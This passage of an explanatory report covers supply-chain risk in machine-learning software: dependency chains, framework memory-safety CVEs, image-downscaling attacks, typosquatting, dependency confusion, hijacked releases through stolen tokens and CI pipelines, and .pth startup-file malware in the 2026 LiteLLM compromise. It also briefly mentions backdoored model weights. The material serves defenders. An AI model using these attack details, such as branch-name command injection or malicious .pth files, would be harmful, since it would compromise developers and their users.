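# Supply-chain risks in machine-learning frameworks and libraries, and government lists of approved AI tools

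## What is an AI system built from, and whom does its builder trust?

The supply chain of an AI system consists of the software, trained models, data and services that its builder takes from others. It is nearly always long. A developer who wants a computer to recognise objects in photographs downloads free code that other people wrote to do the mathematics of a neural network, run it on a graphics chip and open image files. This saves months of work, and the borrowed code is usually better than what one team would have written. But the system also depends on the care and honesty of several thousand strangers. Governments that use AI have begun to make rules about whose products their staff and contractors may install.

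A library is a reusable software package that a program calls. A framework is a large library that people use to build, train and run models. The two most important frameworks here are PyTorch and TensorFlow. Facebook (now Meta) created PyTorch, which today belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Google makes TensorFlow.

### From the install command to a running service

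In a small hypothetical project, a team in an agriculture ministry wants to sort farmers' photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. The team works in Python, the usual programming language for machine learning, and begins by typing `pip install torch torchvision`. The command contacts PyPI, Python's package registry, a public site from which anyone can install packages. PyPI holds 43.6 terabytes of files, and according to its own statistics, the three projects that take up the most space are all builds of TensorFlow.

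By running that command, the team trusts that it has the right package name. PyTorch's package on PyPI is called "torch". The name "pytorch" belongs to a 689-byte placeholder with a message that the user has typed the wrong name. The placeholder still had about 179,000 downloads in 30 days, according to the *pytorch* page on pepy.tech, a service that counts PyPI downloads. The confusion seems to have reached the policy literature too. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports only 15,798 monthly downloads for PyTorch against four million for TensorFlow, probably because it counted downloads of the placeholder. This placeholder is harmless, but a package under another mistaken name might not be.

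At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory, the same command fetches PyTorch from an internal server instead of PyPI. The server, Nexus, keeps copies of packages inside the organisation. For users who need a particular version, LLNL's *pytorch nvidia gpu systems quickstart guide* gives a variant of the command that downloads from PyTorch's own site. Some builds are available only from that site. When PyTorch released version 2.14 in September, it kept the packages for Python 3.15 off PyPI (PyTorch, 2026). The same framework can therefore reach a government computer by at least three routes, and a control on one does not cover the others.

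The command also fetches dependencies, which are other packages that the requested package needs. The metadata for PyTorch 2.6.0 lists at least a dozen on a Linux machine. Some are general-purpose tools, such as jinja2, which fills in text templates, and sympy, which does symbolic algebra. Others come from the chip maker NVIDIA and do the heavy arithmetic on its graphics chips. NVIDIA ships most of these as compiled files, so outsiders cannot read their source code.

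Those packages have their own dependencies. Sympy needs mpmath, and jinja2 needs MarkupSafe. A dependency installed only because another package needs it is called transitive. Alibaba Cloud's *pytorch ubuntu image release notes* list 22 Python packages in the most basic of its ready-made PyTorch 2.3 installations, including mpmath and MarkupSafe, in addition to an operating system, a compiler and Python itself.

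PyTorch's metadata require one exact version of sympy and of each NVIDIA package but allow any version of networkx, jinja2 or fsspec, so two colleagues who run the same install command a month apart may receive different code.

Next, the team needs a model. Training an image classifier from scratch takes many labelled photographs and a lot of computing, so the team starts from a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained and distributes as a file of numbers (the weights), sometimes with code. The file may come through torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, or from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that distributes pretrained models from many makers. The team then retrains the model lightly on its own leaf photographs, a process called transfer learning. Lohn argues that pretrained models are important less for their scores on the original task than because a newcomer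 can adapt them to a different task without designing a network or paying to train one.

A pretrained model also depends on other people's data. For image models the main source is ImageNet, a public dataset of more than 14 million pictures that people labelled by hand in over 20,000 categories. The ministry may never download ImageNet, but the labellers' mistakes can affect the weights that it does download. The team also adds its own dataset, which combines photographs from the ministry's inspectors with, perhaps, a free collection of leaf pictures from a site such as Kaggle.

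Finally, serving software such as TensorFlow Serving loads the finished classifier, accepts a photograph over the network and sends back a label. This is the part of the system that strangers can reach. A farmer's photograph passes from the serving software to a library that opens image files, then to NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers, and then to PyTorch and NVIDIA's packages. The ministry wrote none of this software, and its own code may be a few hundred lines.

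### How much borrowed code, and from how many people

Google Translate is the best-known example of this imbalance. In 2016 Google began to replace the statistical system behind Translate with a neural network, and Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* credits TensorFlow and Google's own chips with making the change possible. Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, cited a talk by Jeff Dean of Google, who said the old system had about 500,000 lines of code and the new one 500. Those 500 lines rely on TensorFlow, which had 2.5 million lines according to Lohn (2021).

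That makes 5,000 lines of framework code for every line of application code, not counting the rest of Google's infrastructure, which Clark puts in the billions of lines. Clark got the figure of 500 from someone who attended the talk, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The example also understates the risk for other users of TensorFlow. Google wrote the framework and employs people who can repair it, while a ministry that builds on it has no such staff.

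Current figures depend heavily on who is counting and what they count. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* covers versions from 2026. OpenNN makes a much smaller competing library and has an interest in making the big frameworks look big, but it counts cautiously, including only C and C++ code in each project's core and leaving out Python, tests and third-party packages. Avetisyan (2023), who directs the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, gives totals several times larger in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence") but no counting method. To measure how many people contribute, ecosyste.ms counts people who have made commits, which are recorded changes to the code, and its *tensorflow / tensorflow* page gives this count for Google's framework. The download figures come from pepy.tech's *torch* and *tensorflow* pages.

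| Measure | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Core C and C++ code, 2026 versions (OpenNN) | 834,319 lines | 1,792,182 lines |
| All code, 2023, method not given (Avetisyan) | 7 million lines | 10 million lines |
| Commits to date (ecosyste.ms) | 105,518 | 158,389 |
| Authors of those commits (ecosyste.ms) | 6,318 | 4,341 |
| Downloads from PyPI in 30 days, 2026 (pepy.tech) | 86.8 million | 21.0 million |

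These figures can count one person more than once and can include programs. The list of PyTorch's most active committers shows one engineer three times, under three email addresses, and its top entry is a program that merges changes automatically, so 6,318 is higher than the number of people who have written code. The Linux Foundation's *Deep Learning Frameworks* page gives higher figures still, 39,997 contributors for PyTorch and 47,426 for TensorFlow, presumably because it also includes people who report bugs or join discussions.

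Download counts exaggerate a package's reach even more, because automated test systems install the same package repeatedly. The pepy.tech totals include that traffic; PyPI Stats' *torch* page lists 57.1 million downloads a month for PyTorch. The number of projects that build on a package may be a better measure of its reach. When version 2.7.1 was the latest, ecosyste.ms listed 6,944 packages and 92,053 code repositories that depended on PyTorch.

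Frameworks are hard to inspect before use, more because they change quickly than because they are large. By ecosyste.ms's count, PyTorch took in 17,009 commits in the year to June 2026, or about 47 a day. Version 2.14 alone contained 2,995 commits from 487 contributors. In announcing it, PyTorch credited engineers at Meta, Apple, NVIDIA, Intel, IBM and Hugging Face, and a few people it identified only by account name. PyTorch is also hard to assign to one country, since the PyTorch Foundation admitted Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, as a platinum member in May 2026. When the frameworks had fewer users than they have now, Lohn already thought it virtually impossible for a builder to find out who had shaped every component.

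### Four dangers

"Supply-chain risk" in AI can mean any of four things, and a measure that works against one may do nothing against another.

An accidental flaw is a programmer's mistake that an attacker could exploit. In the leaf classifier, a bug in the code that opens image files might let a specially made photograph crash the service or run commands on the ministry's server. Once reported, such a flaw normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which is public and lets users look up whether their version is affected. A flaw in one library can also affect the software that depends on it. Most major frameworks use NumPy, so, as Lohn points out, a vulnerability in NumPy is a vulnerability in all of them. Users can usually fix a flaw by installing a newer version.

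An attacker can deliberately tamper with an AI system by slipping harmful code into a genuine package, or by altering a model's weights so that it misbehaves only when a photograph contains a chosen mark. At first there is no CVE to look up, because only the attacker knows about the problem and wants to keep it secret. Installing updates quickly helps with accidental flaws but can increase the risk from tampering, because a team that installs every new version within the hour will also be among the first to install a tampered one.

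An AI system can produce unreliable results without an attacker, even when its software runs normally. For example, according to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, an earlier behaviour in PyTorch's tools for training across several processors "could produce incorrect gradients", the quantities that determine how training adjusts the weights. Low-quality data can also make results unreliable, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, marks it as "not an intentional attack". If the ministry's classifier labels sick leaves as healthy, a scan for known vulnerabilities would not reveal the error. The ministry would have to test the classifier on leaves whose condition it already knows.

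The last danger is loss of access or support. *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) announced that Google would limit its future work on TensorFlow, including TensorFlow Serving, to security fixes, bug fixes and dependency updates, and directed developers of new generative AI to other tools. The decline is gradual, since Google promised more effort on repairs, and it had been visible for some time. Open Hub counted 528 contributors to TensorFlow in the year to April 2025, 12% fewer than in the year before. Some users are slow to upgrade. Version 1.15.5, from a series that Google replaced years ago, still made up 14.8% of TensorFlow downloads on pepy.tech in a recent quarter. Access can also end suddenly if a company withdraws a product or a government orders a host to block users in a particular country.

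### The instruments that governments use

An approved-tools list names the software that staff may use without special permission. For the leaf project, it matters how many layers of dependencies the list covers, because an entry for PyTorch does not show whether anyone has checked mpmath. An exclusion list names products, makers or countries of origin that are prohibited, and allows all other software. A hardened repository holds vetted and rebuilt copies of software, which an organisation installs instead of downloading from the public registry. Lohn proposed something similar in 2021, a government-backed collection of known-good datasets, models and libraries. An internal server can also replace the public registry as the source for installations, but if it merely copies whatever the registry offers, the software has not been vetted.

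## What security flaws do the frameworks contain?

Many of the security flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it set aside for its data. Python programmers rarely encounter such errors, because Python checks each access and stops with an error message. But only the outer layer of a framework is written in Python. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the code beneath it. When a developer calls a Python function, a layer of code translates the arguments and passes them to a compiled routine, called a kernel, which does the arithmetic. Programmers usually write kernels in C or C++, which are fast partly because they omit Python's checks. One operation may have several kernels, one for each type of chip, and each can contain its own errors.

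Kernels work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A colour photograph is a tensor with three dimensions (height, width and colour), and a batch of photographs has four. Each tensor carries a description of its shape, the type of its numbers and their layout in memory, and the kernel uses it to work out where to read and write. A framework has hundreds of operations, and most accept tensors of almost any shape, so the programmer has to foresee empty tensors, negative sizes and dimensions too large for the integer that stores them.

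Sometimes one layer of a framework sets a rule for inputs that another layer doesn't check. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EmbeddingBag, a PyTorch operation that looks up vectors and combines them. Its Python documentation specified how many dimensions its inputs may have, but the C++ code never enforced this. A tool that inspects only one of the two languages would miss the flaw, because the rule is in the Python documentation and the consequence is in the C++ code.

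The code that converts files such as JPEGs and audio recordings into tensors can also contain security flaws. TensorFlow's security policy lists eight formats as safe to accept from untrusted sources, including PNG, BMP, GIF and WAV, and advises users to isolate any process that handles other formats. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is not on the list, so a ministry that let farmers upload JPEGs to its leaf classifier would have to build that isolation itself.

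### One flaw, from input to consequence

CVE-2022-41894 shows how small the mistake can be. The flaw was in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. It affected CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE, an operation that can enlarge three-dimensional data such as a medical scan. The details come from *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*, stack.watch's page of TensorFlow CVE records.

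The last step of the operation adds a fixed number, the bias, to each output value. The output is one long row in memory, with one number per output channel for each position in the scan. After adding the biases for one position, the code should have moved forward by the number of output channels, but it used the number of input channels instead.

If the two numbers are equal, nothing goes wrong. But an attacker could supply a model whose layer has six input channels, two output channels and ten positions. The program then sets aside room for 20 numbers, but its code moves forward six places at a time instead of two. At the fifth position, it adds biases to the 25th and 26th numbers of a row that has only 20. That memory belongs to another part of the program, and the attacker controls how it changes by choosing the biases. The program may crash or carry on with corrupted data. In the worst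 case, a careful attacker can use such a write to run commands.

The attack worked only if the program used TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels. An engineer at Arm, the chip designer, reported the flaw, according to TensorFlow's list of security advisories. The fix replaced one variable name with another. Even without an attacker, the flaw would have made a model with unequal channel numbers return wrong results.

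### From 15 flaws to 3,049

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first studies of security flaws in machine-learning frameworks. It examined TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch. TensorFlow then had about 887,000 lines of code and used 97 Python modules. Caffe had only 127,000 lines but relied on 137 libraries. Torch had 590,000 lines and used 48 modules.

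The researchers found several dozen flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks used, so someone reviewing only the frameworks' own code would have missed them. Eleven were in OpenCV, a library for working with images, and the rest were in NumPy, two image-format libraries and Python's module for WAV audio.

Xiao and colleagues sorted the consequences into three groups:

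- **Crash or hang.** A NumPy function that pads arrays went into an endless loop when it received an empty one. A specially made sound file could therefore freeze a sample program that classified street noises.
- **Wrong classification.** A flaw in OpenCV's reader for BMP images let a file write data outside the image's memory, where it could overwrite the classifier's answer. An attacker could also make the program skip part of the model.
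- **Takeover.** OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for a BMP image's colour table but took the table's length from the file itself. A file with a false length overflowed the space, and the researchers used this to get remote control of a computer running one of Caffe's sample programs.

They demonstrated the crash and the takeover, but described misclassification only as a possibility. They targeted sample programs, and the attacks they described assume that a program accepts files from outside. A classifier connected directly to its own camera is harder to attack, though an attacker might still tamper with the camera or imitate its messages to a server.

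Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) conducted a much larger study, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*. They searched the code history of TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV up to January 2023 for terms such as "crash", "overflow" and "use after free", which they adjusted using the flaws TensorFlow had officially announced. Two of the researchers then reviewed roughly 10,000 matches by hand and identified 3,049 vulnerabilities.

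The total of 3,049 needs caution because the study included only 443 official CVEs, and some of the other entries would count as ordinary bugs elsewhere, such as a change in Keras that prevents a division by zero during training. TensorFlow accounts for 2,154 of the entries and PyTorch for only 217, although PyTorch had nearly three times as many proposed code changes. The gap may reflect record-keeping more than quality, because TensorFlow was the only one of the five that kept official security advisories in its project, and those advisories shaped the search.

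The largest group of flaws, with 950 entries, involves mismanagement of memory, tensors and other resources. Another 418 are faulty calculations, including integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a wrong value. About 97% of the flaws specific to deep learning came from failing to check an operation's settings or the size, shape, type or values of a tensor.

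Lai and colleagues found several reasons why repairs went slowly. Programmers needed to understand the mathematics and the hardware as well as the code. For example, on machines with unequal graphics chips, PyTorch could run out of memory at random and give an error message that misled developers about the cause. OpenCV's developers had to repair one problem with an Intel plugin twice because their first patch made the program far slower and could produce wrong results. Many patches described only the symptom, and few came with steps for reproducing the flaw, so reviewers could not easily tell whether the cause had been fixed.

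### Worse code or harder searching?

Lohn counted six TensorFlow security advisories for 2018, two for 2019 and 34 for 2020. The table continues this series using the numbering in TensorFlow's advisory list and adds yearly CVE counts from stack.watch, which differ slightly.

| Year | Advisories (TensorFlow) | CVEs (stack.watch) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | not given |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 |
| 2020 | 34 | 35 |
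| 2021 | 200 | 201 |
| 2022 | 170 | 164 |
| 2023 | 20 | 22 |
| 2024 | not given | 1 |
| 2025 | not given | 2 |

The number of new CVEs fell in 2022, although Lai and colleagues called the growth in vulnerabilities exponential. They cited 34 vulnerabilities in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. The last two figures are almost certainly running totals, because stack.watch's yearly counts from 2019 add up to exactly 243 by the end of 2021 and 407 by the end of 2022.

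The names of the people who reported the flaws suggest that the jump in 2020 and 2021 came mostly from harder searching. An earlier copy of TensorFlow's list credits one team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 with finding or helping to find 27 of the 34 flaws in 2020. That team and another at Baidu account for 100 of the first 108 in 2021. In 2022, at least 41 of the 170 advisories name members of the Brown University laboratory that built IvySyn. This tool feeds altered inputs to kernels until something crashes, a technique called fuzzing, and then writes a short Python program that reproduces the crash. Christou and colleagues credit it with finding 61 new vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch, which led to 39 CVEs.

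The flaws also seem to have been old. Of those first 108 advisories in 2021, 102 give no earliest affected version. This suggests that the mistakes had been in TensorFlow for a long time, although it could also mean that nobody checked when they were introduced. The code may also have been getting worse, but the number of advisories is a poor measure of quality if a few determined teams can multiply that number by six in a year.

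The same caution applies to the drop after 2022. Google had repaired hundreds of flaws by then, and the most active teams may have moved on. Google may also have narrowed its definition of a security flaw. TensorFlow's current policy counts a memory error in an operation as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless model of the kind used in production. The project also asks whoever reports such an error to demonstrate the attack on a model from Google's parent company, Alphabet. The CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE flaw, which required a specially made model, might not qualify today. If Google introduced this rule around 2023, it would explain part of the drop.

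Researchers still find bugs in the frameworks. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that tries unusual settings for individual operations. The fuzzer found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that caused no visible crash. An official who ranked frameworks by their number of CVEs would penalise the projects that look hardest for flaws and publish what they find.

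### A different picture for the model

An attacker can also exploit the way a library shrinks images. Inception, a well-known image classifier, accepts only pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to shrink larger photographs first. Some libraries do this by keeping certain pixels and ignoring the others, and an attacker who knows which pixels are kept can change just those. In Lohn's demonstration of this attack, a person looking at the full-size image sees the campus of Georgetown University, but the reduced image shows a triceratops.

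Suppose a photograph measures 2,990 by 2,990 pixels and the library keeps one pixel from each block of ten by ten. The attacker needs to change only 1% of the pixels to control everything the model receives. In the ministry's system, an inspector could look at a picture of a diseased leaf while the classifier received a picture of a healthy one.

Unlike the better-known attacks, which mislead a neural network with slight changes to an image, this one leaves the network working correctly on the picture it gets. It is also easier to defend against. Averaging all 100 pixels in each block would drown out the planted one, and an inspector could look at the reduced image instead of the original. Lohn considers the attack easy to detect and stop if defenders know to look for it.

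A similar mismatch can corrupt training data. Xiao and colleagues noticed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes decode the same file differently, so a person who checks a training set by eye may approve images that differ from the ones used to train the model.

### Servers that accept requests from strangers

Flaws matter most in software that outsiders can reach, which in many AI systems is the software that serves the model. vLLM, a widely used program for running large language models, has had several serious flaws since late 2025.

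One flaw in vLLM began with a change in PyTorch. Besides text, vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. A sender can save these in a compact "sparse" form, which records only the non-zero values and their positions. To unpack them, PyTorch sets aside memory for the full array and writes each value at its stated position. If that position lies outside the array, PyTorch writes to memory outside it. PyTorch has checks against this, but they have been off by default since version 2.8.0, and vLLM did not make up for their absence. According to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could crash the server and perhaps run code on it.

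GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists the flaw as published on 20 November. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates it "important" rather than "moderate", partly because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in. vLLM's first fix only turned the feature off by default. Servers with the feature turned on remained open to a related attack until version 0.13.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*.

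Another attack, on vLLM, combined two weaknesses. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker does not know where to write, but when vLLM received a broken image, it returned an error message that contained a memory address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, this reduced the number of possible guesses from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in the JPEG 2000 image decoder that vLLM used through OpenCV and the video library FFmpeg. Nine years earlier, Xiao and colleagues had listed a similar overflow in the JPEG 2000 library that Caffe used.

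Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported that the flaw became public on 2 February 2026 and scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It urged users to install version 0.14.1 immediately. Users can forbid vLLM to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but version 0.14.1 did not enforce this setting for two families of models, so users who had installed it had to patch again. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* attributes this problem to incomplete fixes for two earlier flaws.

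In versions of TensorFlow Serving up to 2.18.0, a request could make a function call itself without limit and crash the server, according to stack.watch. TensorFlow also includes a separate server for spreading work across several machines. It requires no password, does not encrypt its messages and runs any computation it receives. Under TensorFlow's policy, this server is for internal use only, and harm from using it in discouraged ways does not count as a vulnerability. A scan for CVEs would therefore not warn an organisation that had connected it to the internet by mistake.

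It is less clear how often attackers use flaws of this kind. The listing *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* shows 432 CVEs for TensorFlow, none of them in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, although 260 have public exploit code. Much of that code may only reproduce a crash, as IvySyn's short programs do. Many of the flaws also require an attacker to choose the exact tensor that reaches an obscure operation, which a service that accepts only photographs seldom allows. The catalogue covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the absence of TensorFlow flaws from it does not show that flaws in vLLM or other network-facing software have gone unexploited. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks through CVE-2026-22778 when it published its warning, but a detailed technical description was already available.

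### Flaws that AI systems find

Researchers have begun to use language models to find some of these flaws. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer that uses language models to write test programs and learn from the results. FUEL found CVE-2025-55559, which lets an attacker crash TensorFlow through the settings of Conv2D, a basic operation in image models. It also found CVE-2025-46148 in PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up a model by merging several operations into one. The compiler's code treated a certain value as always positive, when it could also be zero, so the merged operation gave wrong answers. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority. Stack.watch does not list CVE-2025-55559 among TensorFlow's flaws for 2025, so the small recent numbers in the table are too low.

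Fuzzers often look for inputs that send a program down a new path, but Xiao and colleagues had already noticed in 2017 that almost every picture takes the same path through an image classifier. A fuzzer also has to run the program and provoke a visible failure, which may require a particular chip or a very large model.

PHOENIX, a method by Yang and colleagues, avoids both problems by reading the code without running it. First, a language model summarises 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of security weakness. Other agents search PyTorch for places where similar mistakes could occur and describe how each tensor passes between Python, C++ and the code for graphics chips. A final agent looks for broken rules, such as a tensor shape that one layer requires and the next never checks.

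PHOENIX found 31 new bugs in PyTorch, and the fuzzers in the comparison missed 30 of them. By July 2026, PyTorch's maintainers had confirmed 26 of the bugs and accepted 20 of the researchers' patches. The total of 31 includes any confirmed mistake in handling tensors, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The researchers' patches matter because someone has to review and install a patch for every flaw that a machine finds. Attackers can run the same kind of search without reporting what they find.

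### Components that nobody repairs

Some software no longer gets patches because its maintainers have stopped fixing it. TorchServe, once PyTorch's own program for putting models into service, was archived in August 2025, but people can still download and run it. An organisation that uses it may take the small number of new CVEs as a good sign, when researchers may have stopped looking for flaws.

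Old versions of maintained projects can also go unpatched. Google fixed the CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE flaw in TensorFlow 2.11 and in updates to versions 2.8, 2.9 and 2.10, but not in anything older. Even a supported version can miss a fix. According to stack.watch, Google fixed CVE-2022-41887, a crash in one of TensorFlow's training functions, in 2.9 and 2.10 but not in 2.8, because the patch depended on newer behaviour in Eigen, a mathematics library that TensorFlow uses. Version 1.15.5, which many people still download, is older than all of these. Its users can move to a current version, which may mean rewriting their programs, or isolate the old one and limit who can send it data.

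## How does malicious code get into an official release?

Updating to the newest version removes old flaws only if that version has not been tampered with. A malicious release is a version of a genuine package, published through its official channel, to which an attacker has added harmful code. It usually still does the job that people installed it for. PyPI's *Incident Report*, on two attacks in March 2026, contrasts such releases with the malware that the registry more often receives, which arrives as new packages. People create 700 to 800 projects on PyPI every day. A harmful new project has no users until somebody installs it by mistake, but a hijacked package may already have millions when the malicious release appears.

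In most of the cases below, the attackers wanted to steal credentials, meaning passwords, keys and tokens. A token is a long string of characters that a program uses instead of a password, and some tokens let their holder publish new versions of a package. Attackers who steal credentials from enough developers will find some of these publishing tokens and can use them to hijack more packages. According to PyPI, this cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials.

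### Misleading names

The simplest method, which requires no break-in, is to register a package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for people to mistype or misremember the popular name. Lohn counts at least 40 cases of this "typosquatting" on PyPI between 2017 and 2020, and one of the attackers got more than half a million downloads.

In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, an undergraduate at the University of Hamburg, tested the method by uploading packages to public registries under misspelt versions of well-known names. The packages did no damage, but they ran his code and sent information back to him. According to Lohn, they reached 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts. Staff in those offices had installed the packages by mistyping a name; Tschacher had not targeted them.

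A public package can also be installed in place of a private one with the same name. Suppose the agriculture ministry keeps a package called leaf-tools on its own server, and its computers look for packages both there and on PyPI. Python's usual installer, pip, gives neither source priority and normally installs the highest version it finds. If a stranger publishes another leaf-tools on PyPI with a higher version number, the ministry's computers will install the stranger's package, even though everyone has typed the name correctly.

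PyTorch publishes an experimental "nightly" build every day. In December 2022, the Linux version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own site. The name was unclaimed on PyPI, and a stranger registered it there. People who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the stranger's package instead of PyTorch's. When a program loaded it, the package collected the computer's settings, the user's login keys for other machines and up to 1,000 files from the home folder, then sent them out disguised as ordinary look-ups of internet addresses.

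The stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI, as it had done with the name "pytorch". The person behind the package called it security research and promised that the data had been deleted, but the victims could not check this.

### Stolen tokens and captured builds

To change the genuine package, an attacker needs the right to publish it, which can be stolen or given voluntarily. Lohn describes an early case of each. In 2018 someone stole the password of the developer who wrote SSH Decorator, a library for secure connections, and changed the code to send out users' secret keys. The developer of Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of maintaining it and handed it to another volunteer, who immediately added code for stealing Bitcoin.

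An attacker who steals a project's publishing token can upload files straight to PyPI without changing the project's source code, which is usually on GitHub. Programmers who inspect the source won't find the harmful code, because it exists only in the files that people install.

An attacker can also take over the build process. In many projects, once the maintainers approve a version, a rented computer automatically fetches the source, builds the installable files and uploads them to PyPI. An attacker who controls this automated sequence, called a pipeline, can make it add harmful code and then publish the result with the project's own credentials and signature.

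An attacker used both routes in December 2024 against Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO family of image-recognition models. Ultralytics had partly automated its handling of changes that strangers proposed on GitHub. The automation copied the name of the proposed branch (a separate line of work on the code) into a command, and the attacker chose a branch name that contained commands. The attacker then tampered with stored files that the release build reused. On 4 December the official pipeline published version 8.3.41 with a hidden program for mining cryptocurrency.

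Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 as a replacement, but the same tampered process had built it, and it contained the same cryptocurrency miner. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions directly to PyPI, using a token that the project had not revoked. A miner is fairly mild malware, since it mostly uses up victims' computing power, and it is easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy. The attacker could have used the same access to steal from users unnoticed. PyPI now warns maintainers that attackers have injected commands through the names of branches and the titles of proposed changes.

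### Code that runs although nobody uses the library

A Python package normally does nothing until a program imports (loads) it. This limited the harm from torchtriton, because PyTorch did not import it by default. The 2026 attackers got around this by using a Python feature intended for another purpose.

Whenever Python starts, it checks the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in .pth. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that these files let a package adjust where Python looks for code. But Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A malicious release therefore only needs to include a .pth file that loads the attacker's code. That code then runs every time Python starts in the same environment (the set of packages installed together), whichever program the user runs.

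If a member of the ministry's team installs a library to try it out and never uses it, the harmful code will still run the next time someone starts the leaf classifier from the same environment, before the classifier itself. It may run sooner, because many code editors start Python in the background to check for mistakes, and a build machine usually starts it again seconds after installing the packages. KBY Technologies, citing an analysis by the security company JFrog, warns that the command that uninstalls a package also starts Python and so runs the startup file again.

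An organisation that wants to know whether it was exposed has to check which machines installed the package. Searching its own code for uses of the library will miss most of the risk.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program send requests to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one interface, with budgets and logs in one place. The gateway has to hold the keys to all those services. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* ("LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a credential stealer"), calls them the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI software. By PyPI's count, LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

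The first attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, which attackers had already compromised, and through it they obtained the token LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI. Scanners are a good point of entry because developers run them automatically, often on the same machines that handle their publishing credentials.

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC. Links in the advisory from OSV, a public vulnerability database, show that the harmful code was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only if a program loaded that file. At 10:52 the attackers published version 1.82.8, which also had a startup file.

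The startup file led to the attack's discovery. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes how researchers at FutureSearch found the attack at 11:48, after their machine crashed. The stealer had a bug that made it start ever more copies of itself, which can happen when harmful code in a startup file launches Python and each new Python process reads the same file. The attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer if they had tested their work better or kept to the first version.

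The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI, and a public notice went up on LiteLLM's GitHub page. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam, and someone using the project owner's account closed the notice as "not planned". A user who checked the page could have concluded that there was no problem.

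Published accounts disagree about how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, gave about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*, and many later articles have repeated their figure. PyPI, which runs the registry and has its records, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure is almost certainly right. Forty minutes after the first upload was 11:19, about half an hour before FutureSearch noticed anything. PyPI did not receive its first report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and its staff then needed another 1 hour and 12 minutes to block the package.

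During that time the malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of around 1,700 a minute. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations did not specify a version and so got the newest. The rest specified an older version and got a clean one.

The same difference protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs. On the day of the attack, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explained in *Security Update* that the image specified exact versions of its dependencies and did not use the compromised packages.

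LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. A later edition of the same notice, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), says this version came from a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks before release. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that investigators linked the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP, and that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members.

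### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second attack on LiteLLM went through its official pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes to projects on GitHub. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and identified the keys it needed to cancel, but it never cancelled the master key.

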